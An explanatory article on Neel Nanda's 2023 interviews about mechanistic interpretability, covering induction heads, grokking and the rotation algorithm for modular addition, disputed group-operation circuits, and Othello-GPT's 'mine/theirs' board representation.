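# Neel Nanda's 2023 interviews on Machine Learning Street Talk and The Inside View

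## The two interviews and the ideas they rest on

Neel Nanda is a researcher at Google DeepMind. He works on mechanistic interpretability, which uses the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out which algorithms it has learned. In 2023 he explained and defended this work in two long podcast interviews, one with Tim Scarfe of Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) and the other with Michaël Trazzi of The Inside View. He argued mostly from examples: a tiny network that had learned a kind of addition, a network trained on the board game Othello, and the large language models he hoped people could come to understand in depth.

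### Nanda, his hosts and the recordings

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and nearly went into finance. Instead he spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but by his own account none of the work really suited him. He then joined the AI company Anthropic to work under Chris Olah, whom he credits with founding the field, and later left to do research alone. He was still independent and about to start at DeepMind when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in early 2023. He told Trazzi that the field had grown to between 30 and 50 people.

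Scarfe's interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Neel Nanda* (2023), came out on 18 June 2023 and runs for four hours and ten minutes. The episode's page has a four-paragraph description, a timed table of contents and a link to a transcript on Google Docs. According to the table of contents, the interview spends nearly half an hour on whether language models learn world models (internal representations of the situation behind the text), and about fifty minutes each on superposition (a way of packing many features into few dimensions) and the risks of superintelligence. The description is in the show's words, so it is decent evidence of which positions Nanda took but poor evidence of how he qualified them.

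The Inside View interview followed on 21 September 2023. Its podcast listing, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023), gives its length as 124 minutes. The conversation probably took place on 3 August, since Trazzi jokingly attributes a line to "Neel Nanda, August 3rd". The Inside View published a full transcript, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, which has some transcription errors (Anthropic appears once as "Entropic").

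Trazzi had listened to all four hours of the MLST episode, and this makes the second interview a partial record of the first. He read out his own summaries of Nanda's claims as prompts and asked Nanda to complete them. One was that mechanistic interpretability is "alien neuroscience for truth seeking biologists in a world of math", which Nanda liked and went on to explain. Trazzi also used the earlier episode to push back. Nanda had just said that people underestimate how far hypotheses can drive this research, and Trazzi objected that on MLST he had kept insisting on being willing to be surprised. Nanda replied that both were true: a hypothesis helps a researcher to get started, and without one it is hard to notice what is surprising. These exchanges show what Nanda was ready to stand by some weeks later, which is less than a record of what he said to Scarfe. When Trazzi asked for the four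 habits of mind he had listed on MLST, Nanda did not remember them and made up the list afresh. (MLST released another long interview with him, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Neel Nanda* (2024), in December of the following year.)

### Reverse engineering a trained network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by a training procedure. The procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a number that is higher the worse the predictions are) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The training loss is the loss on those examples, and the test loss is the loss on examples held back from training. A network that has only memorised its examples has a low training loss and a high test loss. Training doesn't explain how the resulting weights produce the network's predictions.

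Nanda told Trazzi that mechanistic interpretability is the study of reverse engineering the algorithm that a trained network has learned. He told Filan that it is like recovering a program's source code from the compiled binary that a computer runs. The goal is to explain how a single trained network works. Whether another network has learned the same thing is a separate question, and Nanda thinks people too often give up on understanding one network because they can't yet answer it.

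Nanda calls it a "bold hypothesis" that neural networks contain structure humans can understand. His reasoning is roughly that training pushes a network towards some algorithm that does the task, and the network's architecture, a particular stack of linear algebra, makes some algorithms easier to express than others. He says the algorithms most natural for the architecture "are algorithms that make sense to humans". On this account, the structure is a by-product of doing the task well. He made the same point in a later talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, where he said the structure is there because it lowers the loss on predicting the next token.

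The last step is the doubtful one, because a stack of matrix multiplications can implement an algorithm that a person has no hope of following. Nanda does not claim to have settled this by argument. He counts testing the assumption as part of the science, along with not fooling oneself. He had not expected a small network to add numbers using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, but once he found them there, they were ordinary mathematics. So "make sense to humans" should mean that a person can follow the algorithm after finding it, which is a much weaker requirement than being able to guess it beforehand.

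His definition has since loosened. Talking to 80,000 Hours in 2025, he defined it in one line as using a model's internals to understand the model, which no longer requires recovering an algorithm.

### The residual stream and features as directions

Both interviews are mostly about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, a vector. Every layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added:

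stream after layer *n* = starting vector + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*

The numbers in the stream are activations, a word that covers everything a network computes while processing an input. (The weights, by contrast, stay the same from one input to the next.)

Textbook diagrams show a transformer as a stack of layers with thin bypass lines at the side. Nanda told Trazzi that he instead draws one broad channel, with each layer as a small detour. He does this because the vectors in the bypass are much larger than what a layer adds, and because most of the circuits that researchers find skip several layers. Trazzi compared the channel to a main river. Since layers only add to the channel, an early layer's output stays there for any later layer to read, unless a layer in between cancels it out.

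Nanda thinks of a network as a detector of features, which are properties of the input. For the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", these might include that the text is in English, that the current token completes the name of a European landmark, and that a city probably comes next. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. For example, the coordinate along the "English" direction is about 1 if the text is in English and about 0 if it is not.

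Nanda bases his argument for the hypothesis on how neurons compute. A neuron can do little with a vector except measure how far it extends along certain directions and add up the results, so the next layer can immediately use information stored as directions. This strongly favors linear storage but does not rule out other formats, and Nanda calls the hypothesis only the most plausible one. The directions need not line up with single entries in the vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. To find out whether activations contain some piece of information, researchers train a probe on them, which is a classifier kept too simple to compute the answer on its own.

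The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but language has far more features than that. According to Nanda, models represent more features than they have dimensions through superposition, in which features use directions that overlap slightly.

### How a transformer predicts "Nanda" after "Neel"

When Trazzi asked for an algorithm that researchers had found inside networks, other than the one for addition, Nanda used his own name as an example. "Nanda" is unlikely to follow "Neel" in most texts, but it is an excellent guess in a text that already contains "Neel Nanda" five times. Such repetitions are common in language, and to exploit them a model has to find the earlier "Neel" and predict the word that followed it.

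A transformer moves information between positions using attention. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*, which gives a score qᵢ · kⱼ for each. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, which determine how much information comes from each position. The values contain the information to be moved. The head averages them using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at position *i*.

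This is difficult because the head scores every key separately. Suppose the model has just read "Neel" for the second time. The head should attend to the earlier "Nanda", because it came right after the first "Neel". But in the first layer, the key at "Nanda" depends on the token "Nanda" and contains no information about the word before it. A head can learn to attend to the previous position, but that does not help it find a pair of words three paragraphs back. At best, a single layer can raise the probability of words that have already appeared, or of words that tend to go with them, regardless of what came before them last time.

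Two heads in sequence solve the problem:

1. A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at the first "Nanda" now also contains the information "preceded by Neel".
2. A head in a later layer builds its keys from this copied information. At the second "Neel", its query matches keys that encode "preceded by Neel", so nearly all its attention lands on the earlier "Nanda".
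3. The value at that position encodes the token found there, and the head's output raises the probability of "Nanda" as the next word.

The second of these is the induction head. Its procedure doesn't depend on what the two words are, so it can be tested severely on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues, who discovered these heads in a two-layer attention-only network, fed the network a string of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the right places, even though no such text occurs in training. The team also checked the weights. If the account is right, one combination of matrices in an induction head must match a token with itself and another must copy a token to the output, and both showed the expected signature.

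### From two layers to 70 billion parameters

Nanda told Trazzi that induction heads "occur in basically every model we've looked at, up to 70 billion parameters [weights]", and called this one of the best vindications so far of studying tiny models. Trazzi asked whether that number was in the paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), on which Nanda was one of the lead authors. It was not, as the paper only went up to 13 billion. The larger figure came from Nanda's own check of Chinchilla, an unreleased DeepMind model: "I looked in Chinchilla and I have them." There is no particular reason to doubt him, but the 70 billion figure relies on his account.

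Finding induction heads in two models also doesn't show that the heads work the same way in both. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, because they could not determine the mechanism from the weights of large models. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they saw signs of a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour, in which the early head copies forward the position of the previous "Neel" and the later head attends to the position after it.

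Language models predict late words in a text better than early ones. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They propose that induction heads, in a looser form that also matches similar words, might account for most of it. According to MLST's description, Nanda makes the related point that these heads seem crucial for in-context learning to emerge.

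Their evidence comes from 34 transformers followed through training. In every model with more than one layer, the gap between early and late tokens jumped from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 within a short window, and induction heads formed in that same window. One-layer models showed neither change. The experiment I find most telling is left to the numbers themselves: 

the team let each head blend every key with the key one place back, which supplies exactly what a single layer lacks. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning as well, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

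Removing the induction heads is the more direct test. In small attention-only models, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues didn't run this test on their largest models, so their evidence there was correlational. They also gave a rival explanation, that models may first learn to chain layers together during the same window, with induction heads as one of several results.

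Later work has filled in some of this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing induction heads from language models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, tested on artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse than before, while removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference. This is causal evidence from real language models, though the task was well suited to induction. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied when induction heads form. Using a simplified transformer, they proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, found that three of these account for the head's appearance, and showed that the time the head takes to form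 grows with the square of the context length.

Results from Chinchilla are a reason not to read too much into the heads' presence. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (July 2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included Nanda, studied how the model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The heads that mattered attended directly to the letters. They did not use the induction-like method one might reasonably have guessed, which would copy each letter forward onto the text of its answer, find the correct text, and read off the letter.

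## How a small network learned modular addition

Nanda was more confident in the algorithm a tiny transformer had learned for modular addition than in induction heads. On The Inside View he called it "the one that I'm most confident actually is there". Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda chose this task because of a puzzle about how networks learn it.

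### Grokking

The puzzle came from *Grokking*, a 2022 paper in which Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of operations such as addition, division and the combining of permutations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, which had to learn how the symbols were related from the equations alone, rather like solving a Sudoku. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it answered almost all of these examples correctly, but its answers to the other half were no better than chance until about step 100,000. They then improved, and nearly all of them were correct by about step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late change from memorising to generalising "grokking".

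Networks can memorise and they can generalise, Nanda told Trazzi, but normally they do one and stick with it. He repeated a story that the researchers found the effect by leaving a failed run going over a weekend, though he didn't know if it was true. Grokking also occurs only under certain conditions. Power and colleagues saw it mostly when the network had barely enough examples to generalise. With more examples, accuracy on the seen and unseen parts of the table rose more or less together. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda said that it happens sometimes, "if you fiddle with your hyperparameters enough" (hyperparameters are the settings of a training run). The problem attracted him because the networks were tiny and the tasks clean, and he thought that if reverse engineering could explain any mystery about neural networks, it could explain this one.

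### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads two numbers between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions, going through the same set 40,000 times. It soon memorized these questions but did badly on the others until about the 10,000th pass, when its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

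The trained network represents each number as an angle. The angle for a number *a* is *k* × *a* × 360/113 degrees, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum modulo 113, because adding 113 to a number adds *k* full turns, which lead back to the same position. With *k* = 1, for example, the angle for 60 is 191.2° and the angle for 70 is 223.0°. They add up to 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°. That is the angle for 17, the remainder when 60 + 70 = 130 is divided by 113.

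The network stores sines and cosines rather than the angles themselves, so it can't simply add. With *w* standing for the angle that corresponds to the number 1, it proceeds as follows:

1. The embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these and combine the products, following two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
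3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). This peaks at 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113.

With one frequency, the correct answer scores barely higher than its neighbours. At *k* = 1, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding waves of several frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct answer. The network Nanda analysed most closely used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five waves add up to 5 at 17 and to about −2 at 18. The rotation works the same way at each frequency. At *k* = 14, for instance, 60 and 70 are at 156.1° and 242.1°, and their sum comes to 38.2°, again the angle for 17.

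People often marvel that a network learned trigonometry. "No, it memorized 113 numbers," Nanda told Trazzi. "Not that hard, man." The embedding is a lookup table, and *a* has only 113 possible values, so the table needs only 113 points on each wave and could have held any other numbers just as easily. The network cannot compute the sine of an angle between two of those points. Nanda was impressed, though, that training had found the sine curve to be useful.

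The evidence for this account is unusually good. Nanda applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any real extent, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Cosine waves at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Deleting any one of the five from the output raised the loss substantially. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the part of the output that his account left out was slightly hurting the network's performance.

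Other networks can add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained close relatives of Nanda's network to add modulo 59, and described them in *The Clock and the Pizza* in June 2023, two months before Trazzi's interview. A standard one-layer transformer used rotation, which they call the Clock. A network whose attention they fixed, so that it didn't depend on the input, used a different method, the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs and reads the answer from the midpoint's direction from the centre. The network then doesn't have to multiply its inputs, but when two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre itself, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

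If a network uses midpoints, its score for the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the second network. When they reduced its embedding to a single circle, the midpoint formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, and the rotation formula explained 75%. Networks switched sharply between the two methods as the team varied width and attention strength, and some used neither. Nanda's account is still correct for his own network, but it can be wrong for a network with a modestly different architecture.

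### Gradual learning and sudden clean-up

Nanda had reverse engineered the network partly in order to explain grokking, and his conclusion was that "grokking was actually an illusion". Test accuracy does jump. But according to him, the learning behind the jump is gradual and mostly happens earlier, while the test loss seems stuck. In the main network, training went through three phases:

- Memorisation, up to pass 1,400. The training loss falls, and the five frequencies play no part yet.
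- Circuit formation, from pass 1,400 to pass 9,400. Both losses stay flat, but the network gradually comes to rely on rotation for answers it had previously memorised.
- Clean-up, from pass 9,400 to pass 14,000. The network sheds what remains of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly drops.

The test loss stays high through the second phase because the memorised solution is still strong enough to spoil the output of the partly formed rotation circuit.

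Trazzi asked whether there was any evidence that the circuit forms gradually. Nanda said that this was the point of the paper and described a measure called excluded loss. To compute it at a given point in training, one deletes the five frequencies from the network's output scores and measures the loss on the training examples. A memorised solution is spread thinly across all frequencies, so deleting five should barely affect it, but the rotation algorithm should fail without them. Early in training, the excluded loss was about as low as the ordinary training loss. During circuit formation it rose until it was worse than random guessing, while the ordinary training loss stayed very low. The network was therefore shifting from memorisation to the rotation algorithm while still answering the training examples correctly.

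A companion measure, restricted loss, is the loss after deleting all but the five frequencies. It started to fall before the test loss did, although its curve also bends at the moment of grokking, so the transition is not entirely smooth. Both measures require knowing the finished algorithm to decide which frequencies to delete. Nanda and colleagues could trace the circuit's growth in hindsight but could not predict when a network would grok, and the analysis took a great deal of manual work for one small task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still explains grokking by these phases and calls it the setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

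Nanda's explanation for why a network that already gets every training example right would change its method was weight decay, a penalty that training applies to large weights. Memorising is easier to reach, so it comes first. Rotation can do the same job with smaller weights, so the penalty slowly pushes the network towards it. He told Trazzi that the paper did not rigorously show this and said "this is just my guess". Some evidence supported it. The total size of the weights shrank during circuit formation and shrank faster during clean-up. With weaker weight decay the networks took much longer to grok, and with no regularisation (weight decay or any other pressure towards simpler solutions) they never did. However, Power and colleagues had used no weight decay in their best-known run. Nanda and colleagues mention one proposed explanation for such cases, that an instability in the training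 procedure may itself act as a regulariser.

In the same month that the interview came out, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a testable theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. A circuit that memorises needs larger weights as examples are added, while one that learns a general rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. The theory therefore predicts a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient, and below which weight decay favours memorising.

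This implies that grokking can run backwards. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size, and it lost its ability to generalise. They also found that a network trained near the critical size could generalise partially, with a late rise in test accuracy that stopped at 83%. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either behaviour before, so these results support the theory much more strongly than another explanation of the familiar grokking curve would. The theory also requires the general solution to be slower to learn. In a simulation where both solutions developed at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss and there was no grokking.

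Grokking is weaker outside small algorithmic tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the set-up was slightly unusual and the effect much less dramatic. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some researchers suspected transformers were the cause until others observed grokking in simpler kinds of network.

### Permutations and a disputed algorithm

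Nanda's algorithm also covered modular subtraction, multiplication and division, but some of the original grokking tasks involved permutations of five objects, and he had no idea what the networks were doing on those. He brought this up at a party, where Sam Marks and Joe Benton suspected that the answer involved representation theory. Marks later sent him the first draft of an algorithm.

The permutations of five objects form a group, a set whose members can be combined and undone. A representation assigns each member a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining their two members. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and their entries are the sines and cosines that Nanda had found. For the permutations, he pictured a four-dimensional tetrahedron. Each of the 120 permutations of its five corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection that maps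 the shape onto itself, which gives each permutation its own four-by-four matrix.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks look up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiply them, and multiply the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer *c*. The score for *c* is the sum of the diagonal entries of the final product. That sum is greatest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when *c* is the right answer. On this view, modular addition was the simplest case of a more general method.

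Chughtai and colleagues used the algorithm to study universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same things. Most groups have several representations, so different networks could learn different ones. They trained 50 networks on the permutations of five objects, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Most learned a one-dimensional representation, which records only whether a permutation is odd or even, and a four-dimensional one. But the number and choice of representations varied with the seed, and networks did not always learn simpler representations over more complex ones. Nanda told Trazzi that this had "clearly disproven" the strongest version of universality, at least for small models. He still hoped for something like a periodic table, a finite set of algorithms that networks draw from.

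He then said that further research suggested the algorithm "might have just been completely wrong", and that it would be "kind of embarrassing if we just significantly misunderstood the algorithm". He did not name the rebuttal, had not yet read it, and was leaving it to Chughtai to find out whether it was right.

A detailed rival account appeared that December. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". They trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial one-dimensional case. In their account, each neuron typically checks a single fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it puts object 1 in position 5. The neuron receives one number from each of the two permutations, and the two numbers cancel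 exactly when the fact holds. Twenty-five such facts, one for every object and position, are enough to identify any permutation. (The permutations that share such a fact form a coset, hence the title.)

One of their test results is particularly hard to explain with the matrix account. An ordinary neuron in these networks outputs zero when its input is negative, so it misses many cases where the two numbers don't cancel. Stander and colleagues made the neurons respond to negative inputs as strongly as to positive ones. This should help if neurons detect cancellation, and the average loss did fall from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. They could also explain why the earlier evidence had looked convincing, because a network that counts shared cosets produces output scores that correlate with those Chughtai and colleagues had predicted.

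A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. They added that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors. For the four-dimensional representation, these are the five corners of Nanda's tetrahedron, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners. This also explains a puzzling result from the earlier work, that networks strongly prefer this representation to another four-dimensional one. The other representation needs 10 vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

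Wu and colleagues argue that anyone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy faster than by trying every input. They wrote programs that derive such guarantees from the coset explanation and from their own, and ran them on 100 networks. The coset explanation never guaranteed accuracy above zero. Theirs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half, and they claim to understand only the half where it worked. A failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, since the program's estimate may be too conservative. But they also repeated the tampering experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account cannot fit, and the results still seemed to support that account, so the original experiments were weaker evidence for it than they had seemed.

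### Why training finds waves

Researchers keep finding sines and cosines in networks that learn modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that adds numbers shown as pictures. Nanda's analysis of a finished network showed that rotation works, but not why training arrives at it. In October 2026, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* still described this question as not fully answered.

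*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) partly explains how simple two-layer networks settle on particular frequencies. According to the paper, every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. During training, the one that happened to start out strong and with its phases well aligned comes to dominate, and weight decay later removes the others. If something similar happens in transformers, the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in Nanda's network were accidents of its starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* tries to derive the waves from the training data, without assuming in advance that they matter.

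## What a network trained on Othello knows about the board

Researchers disagree about what language models learn from predicting the next token. Some think the models learn only surface statistics, such as correlations between words. Others think they also learn something about the world that the text describes. Twenty-six minutes of the Machine Learning Street Talk interview covered an older dispute behind this question, about systematicity and compositionality. With Trazzi, Nanda approached the question through a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The world in this case is an eight-by-eight board, so researchers can check what the network has learned about it.

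### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and explained it by compositionality, which means that people work out what a sentence means from its parts and how they are combined. A program that manipulates symbols by rules is systematic automatically, but nothing in a neural network's design stops it from learning one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were poor models of the human mind.

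Modern language models handle both sentences easily, so the dispute has shifted to how they do it. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) ask whether the models have become compositional or only imitate it with useful but imperfect heuristics. The models' ordinary behaviour may not settle this. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a language with ten names and ten predicates that can form 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and how to combine them, and another might have learned 100 separate sentences, yet both would talk in the same way. One could tell them apart by looking inside their heads for parts that correspond to the words, or by teaching them a sentence with a new name and seeing whether they understand that name with the other nine predicates. Researchers have tried both approaches on Othello.

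### Training on moves alone

Two players take turns placing black and white discs. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and it had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the team removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data, the error rate was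 only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. Slightly more powerful nonlinear probes, with one hidden layer of neurons, got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. The nonlinear probes got about a quarter of squares wrong on an untrained network, so their accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

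To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a disc and adjusted the activations by gradient descent, layer by layer, until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Correlations between moves in the training games don't explain this well, since no game contains such a board.

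### Mine and theirs

The failure of the linear probes bothered Nanda because, if networks store features as directions, a linear probe should have found the board. In his March 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he wrote that a truly nonlinear representation of the board would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability. The outcome was in doubt, and he later learned that Chris Olah had predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation to be nonlinear.

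Nanda found the answer in a weekend, starting from neurons whose responses seemed to flip every turn. One responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next square along the diagonal when black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when white was. It was detecting an opponent's disc followed by one of the player's own. The network stored discs as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as "black" or "white".

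This is enough to defeat a linear probe for colour. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour is then the product *m* × *t*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *d*, and report black when the sum is positive:

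- The disc is black when *m* and *t* are both +1 or both −1. This requires *a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0, and adding the two gives *d* > 0.
- The disc is white when they differ. This requires *a* − *b* + *d* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *d* < 0, and adding the two gives *d* < 0.

No weights can satisfy both, although a probe could easily read *m* or *t* separately. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned to read the two factors and combine them.

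Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared two sets of linear probes on 1,000 new games. Probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0% accuracy, roughly what one would score by recognising the empty squares, about half of the total, and guessing the colour of the rest. Probes for mine, theirs and empty started at 90.9% in the earliest layer and reached 99.6%, slightly better than the best nonlinear probe for colour, at 98.7%. Others have since reproduced this result. *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026), for example, gives 99.4% to 99.5% for the last three layers.

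Nanda told Trazzi that the network's scheme seems strange to people because they would keep a running picture of the board, update it after every move, and naturally think in black and white. A transformer can't do this, because it has a fixed number of layers and can't feed its finished board back in at the next move. It has to compute the board at every point in the game in parallel. It also predicts moves for both sides. The rules are the same for both with the colours swapped, so representing pieces as "mine" and "theirs" lets it use one set of rules for every turn. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits this account.

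### What a successful probe proves

Nanda warned Trazzi that a probe is something researchers add to a network, and that its success can mislead them in two ways. First, a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. GPT-3, attached to a very dumb language model as a "probe" for nouns and verbs, would identify them whether or not the small model had. Second, the network may contain the information but never use it.

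Othello-GPT was a mild case of the first problem. The nonlinear probes had found a real representation of the board, but they had probably done the last step themselves, turning "mine" into "black". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises this concern about the original experiment. It applies much less to a linear probe, which can't multiply features together.

Only an intervention can deal with the second problem. Nanda first tried a handful of case studies, sometimes adjusting the strength of the edit by hand, and he called them the weakest part of his investigation. The later paper reports the full test on 1,000 positions. The new method added the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the residual stream at each layer instead of using gradient descent. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty"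 direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method and 2.73 with no edit. So the network uses these directions to choose its moves.

The network may not always need its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first got the whole board right with the layer where the network's provisional predictions first matched the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions often matched at an earlier layer, even when the probes had to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that mattered for the legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. They suggested that the network has several circuits for predicting legal moves, including simpler ones that are good enough once the board is nearly full.

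Researchers also have to know what to look for. Li and colleagues tested for black and white because that is how people see the game, and their linear probe's negative result showed only that the network did not store that particular feature as a direction.

### A bag of heuristics

The representation of the board in the middle of the network doesn't explain how the network works out the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. In July 2024, a team in a training programme run by Nanda studied both steps. Its interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), concluded that the network probably does each with many local rules that are usually right, rather than with a compact algorithm.

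One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. For choosing moves, the team listed 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line of enemy discs ending in one of the player's own. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99, which requires few false alarms and few misses. The causal evidence was weaker. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves. The team said it could not rule out a single succinct algorithm running alongside the rules.

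Readers replied that a transformer could hardly work any other way. One compared the network to a standard parallel circuit for adding numbers, which also looks like a mass of tiny logical operations up close. This commenter argued that a list of rules is an algorithm if a short description can generate the whole list. Another pointed out that a neat module for deciding which discs to flip would need as input who owned each disc before the move. Ownership depends on earlier flips, so the module would need its own past outputs, which a transformer can't supply in time. The transformer has to work from incomplete estimates of the past, and it makes sense for these to take the form of rules that are "probably true".

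I find these replies persuasive as far as they go.

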